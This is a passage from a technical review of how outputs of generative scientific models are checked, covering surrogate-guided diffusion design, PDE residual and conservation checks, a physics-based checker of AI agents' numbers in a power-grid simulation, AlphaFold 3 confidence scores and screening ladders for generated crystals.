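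During the last few denoising steps, the method converts the emerging pattern into rectangles. A surrogate gives a direction for moving and resizing them, and a full electromagnetic simulation tests a trial change in that direction. If the response improves enough, the method tries other step sizes in the same direction. Otherwise, it reverses direction or tries random changes, depending on the version. It keeps the best pattern so far, adds noise back and continues denoising. It makes these changes only in the last steps because earlier patterns are unstable and later denoising can erase an edit.

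The table shows the average error on 250 targets. The solver calls include the final check.

| Method | Solver calls per design | Mean error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diffusion | 1 | 0.322 | – |
| Surrogate steers the denoising | 1 | 0.317 | 1.5% |
| Solver tests random changes | 7 | 0.282 | 12.5% |
| Surrogate suggests changes, solver tests them | 7 | 0.261 | 19.1% |
| The same, with random changes as well | 11 | 0.254 | 21.2% |

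On 50 targets unlike the training data, the best version reduced the error by 19.8% with 17 calls. A version with 29 calls did no better.

The method improves the designs but doesn't by itself reduce the time needed to get a verified one. With k solver calls per design, that time becomes (g + ks)/p, so seven calls save time only if they make a valid design more than seven times as likely. Liang and colleagues report average errors rather than the share of boards that meet a specification, so their results don't show whether the method saves time. Seven calls could easily be worthwhile for a demanding specification that plain diffusion almost never meets. For an easy one, it would be better to generate seven boards and keep the best, an option that the main comparison leaves out.

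The surrogate also did better than the second row of the table suggests. When Liang and colleagues used it both to propose and to select changes to the rectangles, without calling the solver during generation, the error fell by 10.8%, more than half the reduction from the seven-call method.

### Generated designs as starting points

If an engineer already plans to optimize a design, a generated starting point needs no separate check, because the optimizer will simulate the design at every step. If the starting point contains a hallucination, such as a strut that carries no load, the optimizer can remove it. The simulations reveal a bad starting point, but it still adds steps or leads to a worse final design.

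In *Conditional Flow Matching for ML-Based Inverse Design Problems*, Felder, Habibi and colleagues (2026) used flow matching, a diffusion model and a GAN in this way on two small two-dimensional problems. One was to make a beam as stiff as possible with a limited amount of material, and the other was to arrange material to conduct heat well. They measured how much worse each successive version of a design was than a reference design, and added up the gaps. A low total means the optimizer started close to a good design or got there quickly.

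For the beam, the median total was 1.2 with flow matching, 1.6 with diffusion and 22.5 with the GAN. The first two are too close to rank, since the flow-matching result varied by about 3 between training runs. The optimizer ended with designs slightly better than the references on average, whether it started from flow-matching or diffusion designs. On the heat problem, diffusion's total was 6.5 times that of flow matching. Its starting designs also missed the required share of material by 11.2% on average, compared with 1.0% for flow matching.

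Flow matching could generate 53 beams per second, about 66 times as fast as diffusion. But diffusion needed only a little over a second per beam, so the difference matters little when each optimization step takes minutes. It would be more useful to know how many simulations engineers avoid by starting from a generated design. The main results of Felder and colleagues don't show this, because they compare the three generators with one another and not with the plain starting design an engineer would otherwise use.

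### Uses that cannot wait for a solver

All three approaches run the solver before anyone relies on the result, so they are too slow for real-time control. On porous structures taken from scans, Wang and colleagues' surrogate took 2.7 milliseconds, while the solver took a median of 16 seconds. A controller that updates ten times a second would make about 160 updates while waiting for one check. An operator could simulate some of the predictions afterward to learn how often they were wrong, but the controller would already have acted on them.

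Large synthetic data sets raise a different problem, because the user wants every sample. Krüger and colleagues created 250,000 combustor designs and labeled them with a surrogate model. Simulating them all would take 24 million core hours. Keeping only the designs with the best surrogate predictions would change the mix that the data set is supposed to represent, and so would optimizing every design.

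These approaches also do not help when a surrogate replaces a single simulation. A planner who wants to know the wind around one building has no list of candidates to shorten and no design to improve. In such cases, the check has to be much faster than the simulation, and the user has to accept that it will miss some errors.

### Simulation is an approximation too

A design that passes a full simulation may still not work when it is built. Zheng and colleagues checked both how accurately their simulation solved its equations and how well it matched physical tests. Refining the mesh beyond their chosen size changed the computed stresses by less than 0.3%, so the simulation solved its equations accurately. They also printed some of the generated shells in resin and crushed them. The measured curves followed the simulated ones well overall, with some discrepancies that they attribute to variations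 in the material, flaws in the printed shape and stresses left over from printing. Refining the mesh could not have revealed these discrepancies, because every mesh represents a perfect shell.

The gap between simulation and reality can be wider elsewhere. The combustor simulations are steady-state calculations that model the turbulence rather than resolve it, and such choices can change the result, as in the two car data sets that Ashton and colleagues compared. Liang and colleagues warn that their simulated boards still need physical testing before manufacture. A generated design gains little from matching its target more closely than the simulator matches reality.

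Simulations can also fail to give a usable answer. In the pore study, 15 of the 429 runs didn't converge or failed a quality check, and the time they took was lost.

### What a cheap check can save

Suppose a fast check catches 95% of bad outputs and keeps 96% of good ones. These rates are similar to those of the variance filter that Aithal and colleagues tested on synthetic data. Out of 1,000 outputs, 10% of which are bad, it lets through 5 of the 100 bad ones and 864 of the 900 good ones. The bad share falls from 10% to 5/869, or 0.6%. If half of the outputs are bad, 25 bad and 480 good ones remain, and the bad share is 5%. In general it is

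π(1 − D) / (π(1 − D) + (1 − π)(1 − F))

where π is the share of bad outputs before the check, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate.

Success rates can be much lower in design tasks. In the pore study, only 1 of the 105 randomly chosen diffusion designs succeeded. If 99% of outputs were bad, the same check would let through about 50 bad designs and 10 good ones per 1,000.

| Bad outputs before the check | Bad outputs after it | Simulations per verified design, without the check | With the check |
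|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 1.1 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 5% | 2 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 84% | 100 | 6.2 |

A fast check saves the most simulations when most outputs are bad, but that is also when it is least able to replace simulation. If 99% of the outputs are bad, the check cuts the number of simulations by a factor of 16, but nobody could use the designs that pass without simulating them. If 10% are bad, it saves hardly any simulations for a user who simulates every design that passes. It is useful there because a user may be willing to skip the simulation and accept that about 0.6% of the passing designs are bad. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on the use. In a synthetic data set of 250,000 items, it would mean about 1,400 bad ones, which might do little harm, but a 0.6% chance that a bracket breaks in service would be far too high.

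Rejecting good outputs does little harm when generation is fast, but in real-time control a false alarm leaves the controller without a prediction when it needs one.

For a new kind of output, the check's detection rate has to be measured with simulations. Suppose the check caught 95 of 100 outputs known to be bad. The true rate could plausibly be as low as 89%, in which case 1.3% of the outputs that pass would be bad, rather than 0.6%. If 10% of outputs are bad, finding those 100 takes about 1,000 simulations, or 83 hours of computing for the shells and 96,000 core hours for the combustor. The check saves computing time overall only if it then screens many more outputs of the same kind, and the measured rate may no longer hold if the generator or the targets change.

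## Can the governing equations give a faster check?

A program can quickly check a generated flow by calculating the residual, the amount by which the flow fails to satisfy the equations that a simulation solves. But a small residual doesn't always mean a small error.

### Evaluating an equation and solving it

The equation −u″ = f describes, for example, the steady temperature u along a rod with a heat source f. On a grid with spacing h, a program estimates the left side at point j from three neighboring values, as (2uⱼ − uⱼ₋₁ − uⱼ₊₁)/h². Subtracting fⱼ gives the residual at that point, and one pass over the grid computes it at every point.

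Solving is harder because changing the value at one point also changes the residuals of its neighbors. The simplest solver adjusts every value so that its residual would be zero if the neighbors stayed the same, then repeats. This solver needs about 5,700 passes to reduce the error by a factor of 1,000 for the two-dimensional version of the equation on a grid with 64 intervals per side. Better methods need far fewer passes, but a simulation of a changing flow often has to solve such a system at every time step.

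Shikhman (2026) timed several checks of this kind, including mass balance and limits on sign, in *PDECheck*, a set of software tests for learned simulators. The checks took about half a millisecond for four 64 × 64 fields on one processor thread. Each room simulation by Jung and colleagues took over a million times as long.

### Balances, limits and repeated steps

Conservation laws give some of the simplest checks. The amount of a substance in a region can change only if some crosses the boundary or a source inside produces it, so

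M₁ − M₀ + τ(B − S) = 0

Here M₀ and M₁ are the amounts at the start and end, τ is the elapsed time, B is the average net outflow and S is the average production. Suppose a block of rock holds 50 units of thin fluid, gains 10 units per hour and loses 2. After an hour it must hold 58, so a map whose total is 52 is wrong, even if its fingers look convincing. The transformer that lost a tenth of the fluid in the viscous fingering study would fail this test.

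Limits on sign and range are even simpler to check. Density and pressure can't be negative, and the share of one fluid in a mixture must lie between 0 and 1. In Shikhman's tests on a three-dimensional gas, all three types of network predicted some negative pressures. A range check can't catch an island of thick fluid in the wrong place, though, because its concentration is within the allowed range.

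Another test compares one long step with two short ones. If the laws don't change over time and the model receives the complete state, predicting 0.2 seconds ahead should give the same result as predicting 0.1 seconds ahead twice. The test requires neither the equation nor a correct answer, but the model's output must be usable as its next input. The test is useless for a model that always advances by the same fixed step, because its long predictions are already chains of short ones.

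Shikhman looked for what such tests miss by planting four defects in an exact solver that computes how a substance drifts and spreads around a ring.

| Planted defect | Error in the state | Two short steps against one long step | Mass imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing ever changes | 7.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Time runs too fast, increasingly so | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0 |
| The substance spreads four times too fast | 5.5% | 0 | 0 |
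| Extra substance appears everywhere | 7.9% | 0 | 3.8% |

The frozen state passes both tests because leaving the state unchanged twice gives the same result as leaving it unchanged once, and no mass is lost. Excess spreading also passes both. Substituting outputs from closely spaced times into the full equation would reveal all four defects, but this requires knowing the drift speed and the spreading rate.

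Trained networks can also pass a balance test while being badly wrong. On coarse simulations of a magnetized gas, one of Shikhman's networks, a U-Net, had an error of 24% in the predicted state. Its mass imbalance in one eighth of the domain was 0.39%, slightly less than the 0.41% of the reference data. (The reference data don't balance exactly because the program has to estimate the flow across the boundary from a coarse grid and only two moments in time.)

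Training a network to pass a test doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Shikhman trained some networks to make two short steps agree with one long step. For a drifting substance, the disagreement fell from 0.23% to 0.16%, but the error after four full-length steps rose from 0.89% to 1.03%.

### How a small residual can hide a large error

Suppose the equations are Au = b with A = diag(1, 0.001) and b = (1, 0.001), which means u₁ = 1 and 0.001 × u₂ = 0.001. The solution is (1, 1). The candidate (1, 0) has a residual of (0, −0.001), whose length is 0.1% of the length of b, but its error is 71% of the length of the solution. The candidate (1.1, 1) has a residual of 10% and an error of 7%. Ranking the two by residual would put (1, 0) first, even though its error is ten times as large.

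Jiang, Wang and colleagues call this the residual-reconstruction gap in *Error-Conditioned Neural Solvers* (2026). For linear equations, a residual of size ε can correspond to an error as large as ε/σ, where σ is the smallest factor by which the matrix A scales an error (its smallest singular value). In the example, σ is 0.001, so the error can be up to 1,000 times the residual.

Broad errors tend to be harder to detect from the residual than fine ripples. Suppose the rod has length 1 and its ends are held at zero. A broad error of 0.1 × sin(πx) leaves a residual of height 0.1π², or about 1. A ripple of 0.001 × sin(20πx), which has twenty half-waves, leaves a residual of height 0.001 × 400π², or about 3.9. The ripple is 100 times smaller than the broad error, but its residual is four times as large, because differentiating a wave twice multiplies its height by the square of its frequency.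 This also makes the simplest solver slow, because broad errors barely affect the residuals it uses to make corrections.

This weakness matters when checking generative models because their errors are often long-range. A conservation balance helps because it adds up a broad error over the whole region.

Near a resonance, the residual can be almost useless as a check. *Transferability of Learned States in Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) gives the example −u″ − (π² − δ)u = f with δ = 10⁻⁸, which can describe a string driven almost exactly at its natural frequency. The equation has only one solution, but adding sin(πx) to that solution hardly changes the left side. A candidate with an error of 100% can therefore have a relative residual below one billionth.

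Jiang and colleagues found the gap in trained networks too. They tested PINO, a network whose weights can be adjusted for each new case to reduce the residual. The test problems were waves of a fixed frequency (the Helmholtz equation), an ordinary two-dimensional flow and a more turbulent one called Kolmogorov flow. Residuals are comparable only within a row.

| Problem | Residual, before and after adjustment | Error, before and after adjustment |
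|---|---|---|
| Helmholtz waves | 50 → 9.7 | 4.2% → 6.4% |
| Two-dimensional flow | 0.00085 → 0.000023 | 3.6% → 1.2% |
| Kolmogorov flow | 3.5 → 0.048 | 8.1% → 21% |

The adjustment reduced the residual every time but reduced the error only for the ordinary flow. The two-equation example suggests why. Starting from (0, 0), one step of gradient descent on the squared residual, with a step size suited to the first equation, gives (1, 0.000001). The residual is then almost zero, but the second value needs about 700,000 more steps to get halfway to its target. Minimizing the residual removes the errors that strongly affect it and leaves the rest. This doesn't explain why two of the errors rose. Perhaps changing the weights to repair fine detail disturbed broad features that barely affect the residual. A low residual is weaker evidence of accuracy when a model has been optimized to produce it.

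### When the residual does limit the error

For a linear equation, the error e satisfies Ae = r, where r = Au − b is the residual. In the example, solving this equation with r = (0, −0.001) gives e = (0, −1), the exact error. But this equation is the original problem with a different right-hand side, so solving it takes as much work as a simulation.

A check can be faster than solving a nonlinear equation, because a solver usually repeats a linear calculation many times. *Learning inadequacy of Bayesian neural operators for PDE-constrained inference and design* (2026) performs that calculation once, starting from the network's prediction, and uses the resulting correction to estimate the error. The guarantee for this estimate holds only if the prediction is already close enough to the solution, which is hardest to ensure for an unfamiliar case.

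*The Coercivity Gap in Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) explains that the way one measures the residual has to match the kind of error one wants to limit. For the rod, one can divide each wave's residual by its frequency, which gives 0.1π = 0.31 for the broad error and 0.001 × 20π = 0.06 for the ripple. These numbers are the steepest slopes of the two errors, and the broad error now scores higher, as it should. *Variationally correct physics-informed operator learning for nonlinear partial differential equations* (2026) proves more generally that, for nonlinear equations under certain stability conditions, a suitably measured residual and the error stay within constant factors of each other near the solution.

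Whether the result is useful depends on the size of those factors. For the string near resonance, the error can be 10⁸ times the residual, so even a residual of one millionth would allow an error of 100. *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) stresses that a small residual doesn't imply a small error without a stability estimate. An engineer therefore needs some mathematical knowledge of the equation before choosing a threshold.

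### What else the test needs

Even a well-behaved equation gives a useful check only under several further conditions:

- The output must include every field in the equation. Jung and colleagues' airflow maps contain velocity but no pressure, so one can check conservation of mass directly but not the momentum equation. Some of Shikhman's data sets also lack fields. One contains the height of shallow water but not its velocity, which rules out a check on energy or on flow between regions.
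- The check must cover the boundary and starting conditions. Still air at uniform pressure satisfies both Navier–Stokes equations exactly when no outside force acts, so a map of a room with no airflow has a residual of zero even if the inlet should be blowing.
- The grid must be fine enough. *Transferability of Learned States in Neural PDE Solvers* adds the ripple sin(mπx) to the true solution sin(πx) and evaluates the residual only at multiples of 1/m. The ripple and its residual are zero at all those points, so the candidate passes with an error of 100%.
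- Someone must know the equations and their coefficients. A correct mean flow doesn't satisfy the plain Navier–Stokes equations, because averaging adds terms for the turbulence, and engineers only have approximate models of those terms.

If the equations are only partly known, researchers can try to learn the rest. In *PHDME*, Tan, Givens and colleagues (2026) fitted a function for a system's energy to sparse measurements and used it to calculate a residual for training a diffusion model. They still had to specify the general form of the dynamics, such as the type of friction. A residual calculated this way measures agreement with another learned model, which may be wrong.

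Correct outputs rarely have a residual of exactly zero, because derivatives computed on a grid are only approximate. The user therefore has to set the threshold by measuring the residuals of known correct fields on the same grid.

### Checking an agent's numbers against a power grid

A physical model can also test numbers in messages between AI agents. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) simulates a rural power grid with 97 connection points, called buses. Every 15 minutes, one agent forecasts the load and renewable output, and another estimates the voltages. A third, the dispatcher, controls the batteries and sets how much renewable power to curtail (leave unused). It also reports a predicted maximum voltage and the total power curtailed. Only the dispatcher is a language model, a tiny one with 0.83 million parameters.

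GridAnchor compares the agents' claims with one another, with the available measurements and with a linear approximation of the power-flow equations. For example, if the forecasts imply that the grid needs 5 megawatts from outside but the substation meter shows 8, 3 megawatts are unexplained. GridAnchor also calculates the total curtailment from the dispatcher's own settings and compares it with the stated total. A small transformer combines these differences into a score for each claim, and the scores of claims known to be correct determine the alarm threshold. The check takes about 4 milliseconds.

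Bahi and Masrur planted errors in the messages, such as values in the wrong units, and measured each detector's average precision (the area under the curve of precision against detection rate). Random guessing would score about 0.04. GridAnchor scored 0.846 and a purely data-driven detector 0.837, a difference within the margin of error. A method that compared repeated answers scored 0.874 when it was given the minimum size for an error to count.

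GridAnchor's ranking varied by agent, which the overall scores don't show. It did best on the dispatcher's messages, scoring 0.905 against 0.753 for the next best method. On forecasts it scored 0.856, while comparing repeated answers scored 0.956. This makes sense because a program can calculate the consequences of the dispatcher's claims, but a forecast for one bus has little effect on the measurements.

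The same pattern appeared in errors the agents made without tampering. GridAnchor flagged all 18 false statements about curtailment but only 27% of the faulty load forecasts. It also missed most outdated messages whose numbers were consistent with each other. When GridAnchor could correct the dispatcher's actions, no bus voltage readings fell outside the permitted range on the test days, compared with 0.07% without protection. Simpler detectors connected to the same correction system did almost as well.

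### Building the equations into generation

If a model obeys the equations from the start, fewer of its outputs should need rejecting. One way to encourage this is to penalize the residual during training. But the outputs must also resemble the data, and a change that improves one goal can worsen the other. Physics-Based Flow Matching, introduced in *Physics vs Distributions* (Baldan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), combines the gradients of the two goals into an update that improves both if the steps are small enough.

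Partway through generation, the network's best estimate is an average of several possible results, and an average of valid solutions may not be valid. For example, 1 and −1 both satisfy u² = 1, but their average, 0, doesn't. Baldan and colleagues therefore run the remaining generation steps during training to get a finished sample before they calculate its residual. With four such steps on their simplest problem, each training iteration took 3.7 times as long as in ordinary flow matching, but generation was no slower.

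A stricter approach, called projection, moves each sample to the nearest state that satisfies the equations. If two cells must hold 4 units in total and the model generates (1, 2), projection gives (1.5, 2.5). Rochman Sharabi and Louppe, in *Enforcing governing equation constraints in neural PDE solvers via training-free projections*, note that enforcing linear constraints like this one takes little computation. Nonlinear constraints are harder, and flows that change over time are especially difficult because a correction at one moment affects later moments. PCFM, a method by Utkarsh and colleagues, applies such corrections repeatedly during generation.

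Baldan and colleagues tested several methods on steady flow through porous rock and airflow around a pitching wing section. The table shows the residual and the distance between the generated and true distributions. Lower is better for both, and the units differ between the two problems.

| Problem and method | Residual | Distance from the true distribution | Time per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, plain flow matching | 4.16 | 0.059 | 0.10 s |
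| Rock, Physics-Based Flow Matching | 0.84 | 0.138 | 0.10 s |
| Rock, PIDM (an earlier residual penalty) | 0.02 | 3.103 | 2.05 s |
| Wing, plain flow matching | 11.0 | 2.7 | 0.06 s |
| Wing, Physics-Based Flow Matching | 0.34 | 1.8 | 0.06 s |
| Wing, PCFM (projection) | 0.14 | 4.0 | 3.9 s |

For both problems, the method with the lowest residual produced the least accurate distribution of those shown. Physics-Based Flow Matching improved both measures for the wing, so the two don't always conflict. A conventional simulation of the wing takes about 76 minutes, so even the projection method is fast by comparison. The wing residual covers only the ideal gas law and a formula for friction at the surface, so a generated flow with a low residual may still violate the full flow equations.

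*PhysicsCorrect* (Huang and Perdikaris, 2026) also leaves the model unchanged, but corrects its predictions at run time. It approximates the equations near each prediction by linear ones and calculates the change that would bring the residual to zero. The slow part of this calculation is inverting a large matrix, so the method does this once in advance and reuses the result at every step. On three kinds of problem, including fluid flow and waves, it reduced errors by a factor of up to 100 and added less than 5% to the running time.

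Reusing a linear approximation works only if the prediction is already fairly good. When the prediction is far from the solution, the approximation can shift it in the wrong direction. Jiang and colleagues ran a flow test in which the error was 10.7% with PhysicsCorrect and 3.5% for a plain network without correction. This result fits the theory, although they were testing a rival to their own method.

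Their alternative gives the residual to a second network as an input. The residual shows where the prediction violates the equations, and the network learns from correct solutions how to repair the prediction, usually over several rounds. The second network's error on the same flow was 0.22%, and it took 0.19 seconds, compared with 23.3 seconds for the numerical solver. Adjusting PINO took 44 seconds and PCFM took 192 seconds, both slower than the solver. In terms of the cost formula for a verified design, such methods reduce the number of bad outputs but can make generation slower than simulation.

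A low residual after such a repair doesn't guarantee a correct answer. When Jiang and colleagues started their method from very different initial guesses, the residual always fell to about the same level, but the remaining error varied.

### Valid samples in the wrong proportions

Even if every sample satisfies the equations exactly, the distribution of the samples can be wrong. *The Right Measure for Physics-Constrained Generation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows this for methods that make samples from an existing model satisfy the equations and then use their spread to measure uncertainty.

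Suppose two equally long stretches of a curve, A and B, contain valid states, and the model considers both equally plausible. Moving a state off the curve by 1 unit raises the residual by 1 at A and by 4 at B. In practice the equations hold only approximately, so suppose a residual of up to 0.01 is acceptable. The acceptable band then extends 0.01 on either side of the curve at A but only 0.0025 at B. It has four times the area at A, so 80% of the samples should come from there. Moving each sample to the nearest point on the curve ignores this difference and gives about 50% to each. In general, the correct density includes the factor

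1/√det(JJᵀ)

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the residual. Xu and colleagues call this the co-area correction, and chemists have long used it in simulations of molecules with fixed bond lengths.

Xu and colleagues measured the effect by using three pressure readings to estimate how easily fluid passes through different parts of a material. As a reference, they drew many random candidates and kept those that matched the readings very closely. Projection got the spread wrong by 96% on average, and steering the samples toward a low residual got it wrong by 56%. Their corrected sampler was within about 1%. On another problem, where the sensitivity of the residual varied little, all the methods gave nearly the same answer. Reweighting projected samples afterward doesn't reliably fix the error, and in one test it made the samples worse.

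The objection applies to an engineer who reads the share of samples above a threshold as a probability, but not to one who wants only one valid flow. It also doesn't apply to models trained directly on simulated pairs of causes and measurements, because those pairs already have the right proportions. By September, *PMosFM* (2026), a fast generator with built-in physical constraints, was using the corrected density as its target.

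Constraints can also improve one part of an output while making another worse. In *SF-Flow*, Wang, Fernandez-Zelaia and colleagues (2026) generated artificial X-ray images of concrete that should match a prescribed map of pores, cement paste and main structure. The constraint is the map rather than a physical equation. The basic method controls only features wider than about seven pixels, so they tested an extra penalty on misplaced boundaries. The table shows the share of each material's prescribed pixels that came out as something else.

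| Material | Without the boundary penalty | With the boundary penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cement paste | 4.75% | 2.59% |
| Main structure | 2.33% | 1.88% |
| Pores | 6.10% | 11.33% |

In the version with the penalty, the share of missing or misplaced pore pixels nearly doubled, and the pore error also rose in larger images. That version also had a looser limit on the broad features, so the penalty may not be the only cause. The overall similarity between the images and their maps still rose from 0.86 to 0.94, so an engineer who chose by that score would get worse images for measuring porosity.

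## Can a second learned model do the checking?

When nobody can write down a rule that separates good outputs from bad ones, engineers can train a second network to do it. The combustor benchmark used surrogate models this way. Such a checker takes a fraction of a second per output and doesn't need the governing equations. The main risk is that it misses the errors the generator makes, especially if both learned from the same data.

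Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are wrong and the checker misses 5% of errors of every kind. Then 0.5% of all outputs are undetected errors. Now suppose half of the errors occur in cases that neither model's training set covers, and the checker misses 80% of those and 5% of the rest. It then misses 42.5% of all errors, and undetected errors rise to 4.25% of outputs. A test on familiar cases would still show a miss rate of 5%.

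### Invented structure in AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, predicts the positions of atoms in proteins and in their complexes with DNA, RNA and small molecules. A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, and most chains fold into a fixed shape. Some stretches, known as intrinsically disordered regions, stay flexible and have no single correct structure, so a neat fold predicted there is a hallucination.

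Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) explain why this became a problem in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*. AlphaFold 2 was not a generative model, and it drew disordered regions as loose ribbons that a biologist could recognize at a glance. AlphaFold 3 uses diffusion, so each sample has sharp local detail even where the network is uncertain about the positions. To counter this, the developers used cross-distillation, adding structures predicted by an earlier model, AlphaFold-Multimer, to the training data. Disordered regions usually appear in these structures as long, extended loops, and AlphaFold 3 learned to draw them the same way. This greatly reduced the hallucinations but did not eliminate them.

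AlphaFold 3 has a confidence head, a part of the network that predicts how accurate each part of the structure is. Diffusion training covers only one denoising step at a time, so it never produces a finished structure for the head to score. Abramson and colleagues therefore ran a short version of the full generation during training, with larger steps than normal. They compared the result with the experimental structure and trained the head to predict the errors.

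The head's best-known output is the pLDDT, a prediction of a score called the local distance difference test. *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* describes calculating the true score from all pairs of atoms within 15 ångströms of each other in the experimental structure. The score is the average of four percentages, which are the shares of pairs whose distance in the model is right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. For example, shares of 60%, 80%, 90% and 98% give a score of 82 out of 100. A pLDDT below 50 often indicates disorder.

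A standard run generates 25 structures and ranks them mainly by confidence. The ranking also includes simple geometric terms. One penalizes overlapping atoms, and another favors structures with more surface exposed to the surrounding water, because a loose loop exposes more than an invented compact fold. The penalties help only if at least one of the 25 structures is free of the fault. In a test on small molecules bound to proteins, 4.4% of the top-ranked structures had mirror-image errors even though the ranking penalized them.

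### Why a network can predict errors that it can't avoid

Predicting an error requires less information than correcting it. Suppose a loop takes position A in half of all similar proteins and position B in the other half, and nothing in the sequence shows which. A generator that picks one will be wrong half the time. A second network trained on the generator's past errors can learn that the generator gets such loops right only half the time and give them all low scores, even if it can't determine which position is correct.

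The generator's training doesn't supply this information directly, because it rewards realistic structures, and both positions are realistic. But the confidence head can learn only from measurable errors that occurred in training. It also uses the same internal representation of the protein as the generator. If that representation wrongly matches a sequence to a familiar fold, the structure and the confidence score can both be wrong.

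### How well does low confidence track disorder?

Abramson and colleagues found that confidence tracked accuracy well on recent experimental structures, and that hallucinated regions typically had very low confidence. But experimental structures mostly show the ordered parts of proteins, so disordered regions need a separate test.

In *Critical Assessment of Protein Intrinsic Disorder Round 3*, Mehdiabadi, Del Conte and colleagues (2025) tested methods for predicting disorder against experimental annotations that were not available when the methods were developed. On 319 proteins, AlphaFold 3's confidence score, pLDDT, ranked 13th and AlphaFold 2's ranked 11th. A measurement of how exposed each residue is in the AlphaFold 3 structure ranked fifth, with an AUROC of 0.947. Low confidence is therefore a useful sign of disorder, but this simple measurement of the predicted structure is a better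 one. Mehdiabadi and colleagues also noticed that AlphaFold 3 often gave a region higher confidence than AlphaFold 2 had.

*Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins* (2025) reports less favorable results. In 72 proteins with known disorder, the pLDDT did not match the experimental annotation for 32% of residues. The study attributes 10 percentage points to context, since some regions fold only under certain conditions, and counts the other 22 as hallucinations. Those 22 points include ordered residues with low confidence, which are false alarms, so confidently invented structure must account for less than 22% of residues.

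### Confident predictions that were wrong

Several studies have looked for cases where the confidence score fails. *AlphaFold 2, but not AlphaFold 3, predicts confident but unrealistic β-solenoid structures* examined sequences made of repeats, which AlphaFold 2 tends to fold into a regular coil. Of 32 such coils, eight were probably disordered in reality, and seven of those eight had a pLDDT above 70. AlphaFold 3 produced more coils but gave them lower confidence, so its confidence scores became more reliable even though its structures did not improve. *Fold or flop* found that AlphaFold 2 also predicts long helices in regions that experiments show to be disordered, and that standard quality scores can't distinguish these helices from real ones.

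AlphaFold 3 can also fail by predicting the same fold after mutations that should change it. In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) replaced between 5% and 70% of the residues in 200 proteins, choosing substitutions that should be as disruptive as possible. With 40% replaced, single-chain proteins still had the same predicted fold on average. The average ranking score was 0.73 with 5% replaced and 0.62 with 20% replaced, both above the 0.6 that users commonly treat as high confidence.

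Nobody determined the real structures of these altered proteins. Natural proteins can differ in more than half of their residues and still share a fold, so an unchanged prediction isn't necessarily wrong. Better evidence comes from 15 proteins that experiments have shown to switch folds. Feldman and colleagues altered the residues responsible for the switch, and the predicted structures hardly changed.

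They also found that confidence rose with the quality of the best matching structure in the training set, as one would expect if the generator and the confidence head rely on the same remembered examples. The scores picked the most accurate of the available structures at most 35% of the time, but they can still help to choose a good one. For antibodies, Abramson and colleagues found that the top-ranked structure kept improving as they increased the number of random seeds to 1,000.

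### A ladder of checks for crystals

Chemists who generate crystals use a series of checks, starting with the fastest. Simple rules remove crystals whose atoms are too close together. Learned models then estimate the properties of the rest, and the chemists run density functional theory (DFT) only on the few that remain.

The most important learned model is the machine-learned interatomic potential. It is trained on DFT calculations and predicts the energy and the force on each atom from the positions of the atoms. A program can then relax the crystal by moving the atoms along the forces until the forces almost vanish.

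*DiffCrysGen* (Mal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used such a ladder to look for magnets without rare-earth elements. The table shows how many crystals remained after each step.

| Step | Type of check | Crystals left |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | – | 1,300,000 |
| No atoms within 0.5 ångströms of each other, no duplicates, not in the training data | Rule | about 1,060,000 |
| No rare earths or other heavy elements | Rule | 237,011 |
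| Formation energy low enough | Learned predictor | 104,136 |
| Magnetization high enough | Learned predictor | 2,488 |
| No atoms within 1 ångström of each other | Rule | 1,226 |
| Three elements, high symmetry | Rule | 187 |
| Relaxation succeeds | DFT | 155 |
| Both targets still met | DFT | 127 |
| Close to stable | DFT | 30 |

The computation needed per crystal rises steeply from the simplest check to DFT. The model generates about 308 crystals per second on one graphics processor, so 1.3 million take about 70 minutes. Checking distances takes simple arithmetic, and a property predictor needs a single pass through a network. Relaxing a crystal with a potential can take hundreds of such passes, and Mal and colleagues considered it impractical to assess the stability of all 1.3 million. A DFT relaxation also has to solve for the electrons at every step. Mal and colleagues judged DFT possible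 but computationally demanding for 2,488 crystals, and reduced the number to 187 first.

The learned predictors did well on the properties they had been trained to predict. Of the 155 crystals that relaxed successfully, 127 (82%) met both targets in DFT. But the formation energy only compares a crystal with its pure elements, so a crystal can pass that test and still break down into other compounds. Chemists measure this risk by the energy above the convex hull, which is how much energy the crystal could release by turning into the most stable mixture of competing compounds. No earlier step had checked this energy, and only 30 of the 127 crystals were within 0.1 electronvolts (eV) per atom of the hull.

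Mal and colleagues ran DFT only on crystals that had passed every earlier step, so the results show how many bad crystals got through, but not how many good ones those steps rejected.

### How far can a potential replace DFT?

Mal and colleagues also relaxed the 187 candidates with a potential called MatterSim. When they relaxed 75 of the resulting crystals again with DFT, the atoms moved by only 0.05 ångströms on average. The two methods agreed less well when a generated crystal was far from equilibrium. For example, they relaxed one compound of cobalt, manganese and oxygen into two different crystals. A potential is therefore least dependable for badly formed structures, which most need checking.

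Later work relies on potentials more heavily. *Property-Guided Diffusion for Inverse Design of Crystalline Materials* (Mal, Mishra and Sen, July 2026) reported success rates of 12.3% for magnets and 3.9% for hard materials. MatterSim assessed the crystals' stability, and other learned models predicted their magnetization and hardness. MatterSim's reported average error in formation energy is 0.025 eV per atom, which is small compared with the usual 0.1 eV limit for stability. But the success rates still measure agreement among learned models, and an error shared by those models would raise them.

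Errors can be far larger on unfamiliar crystals. *Site-orbit masked twin-branch Transformer for symmetry-constrained crystal generation* (2026) compared a learned energy predictor with DFT on crystals whose atoms were arranged in patterns absent from the known data. The predictor's average error was 0.768 eV per atom, more than seven times the stability limit.

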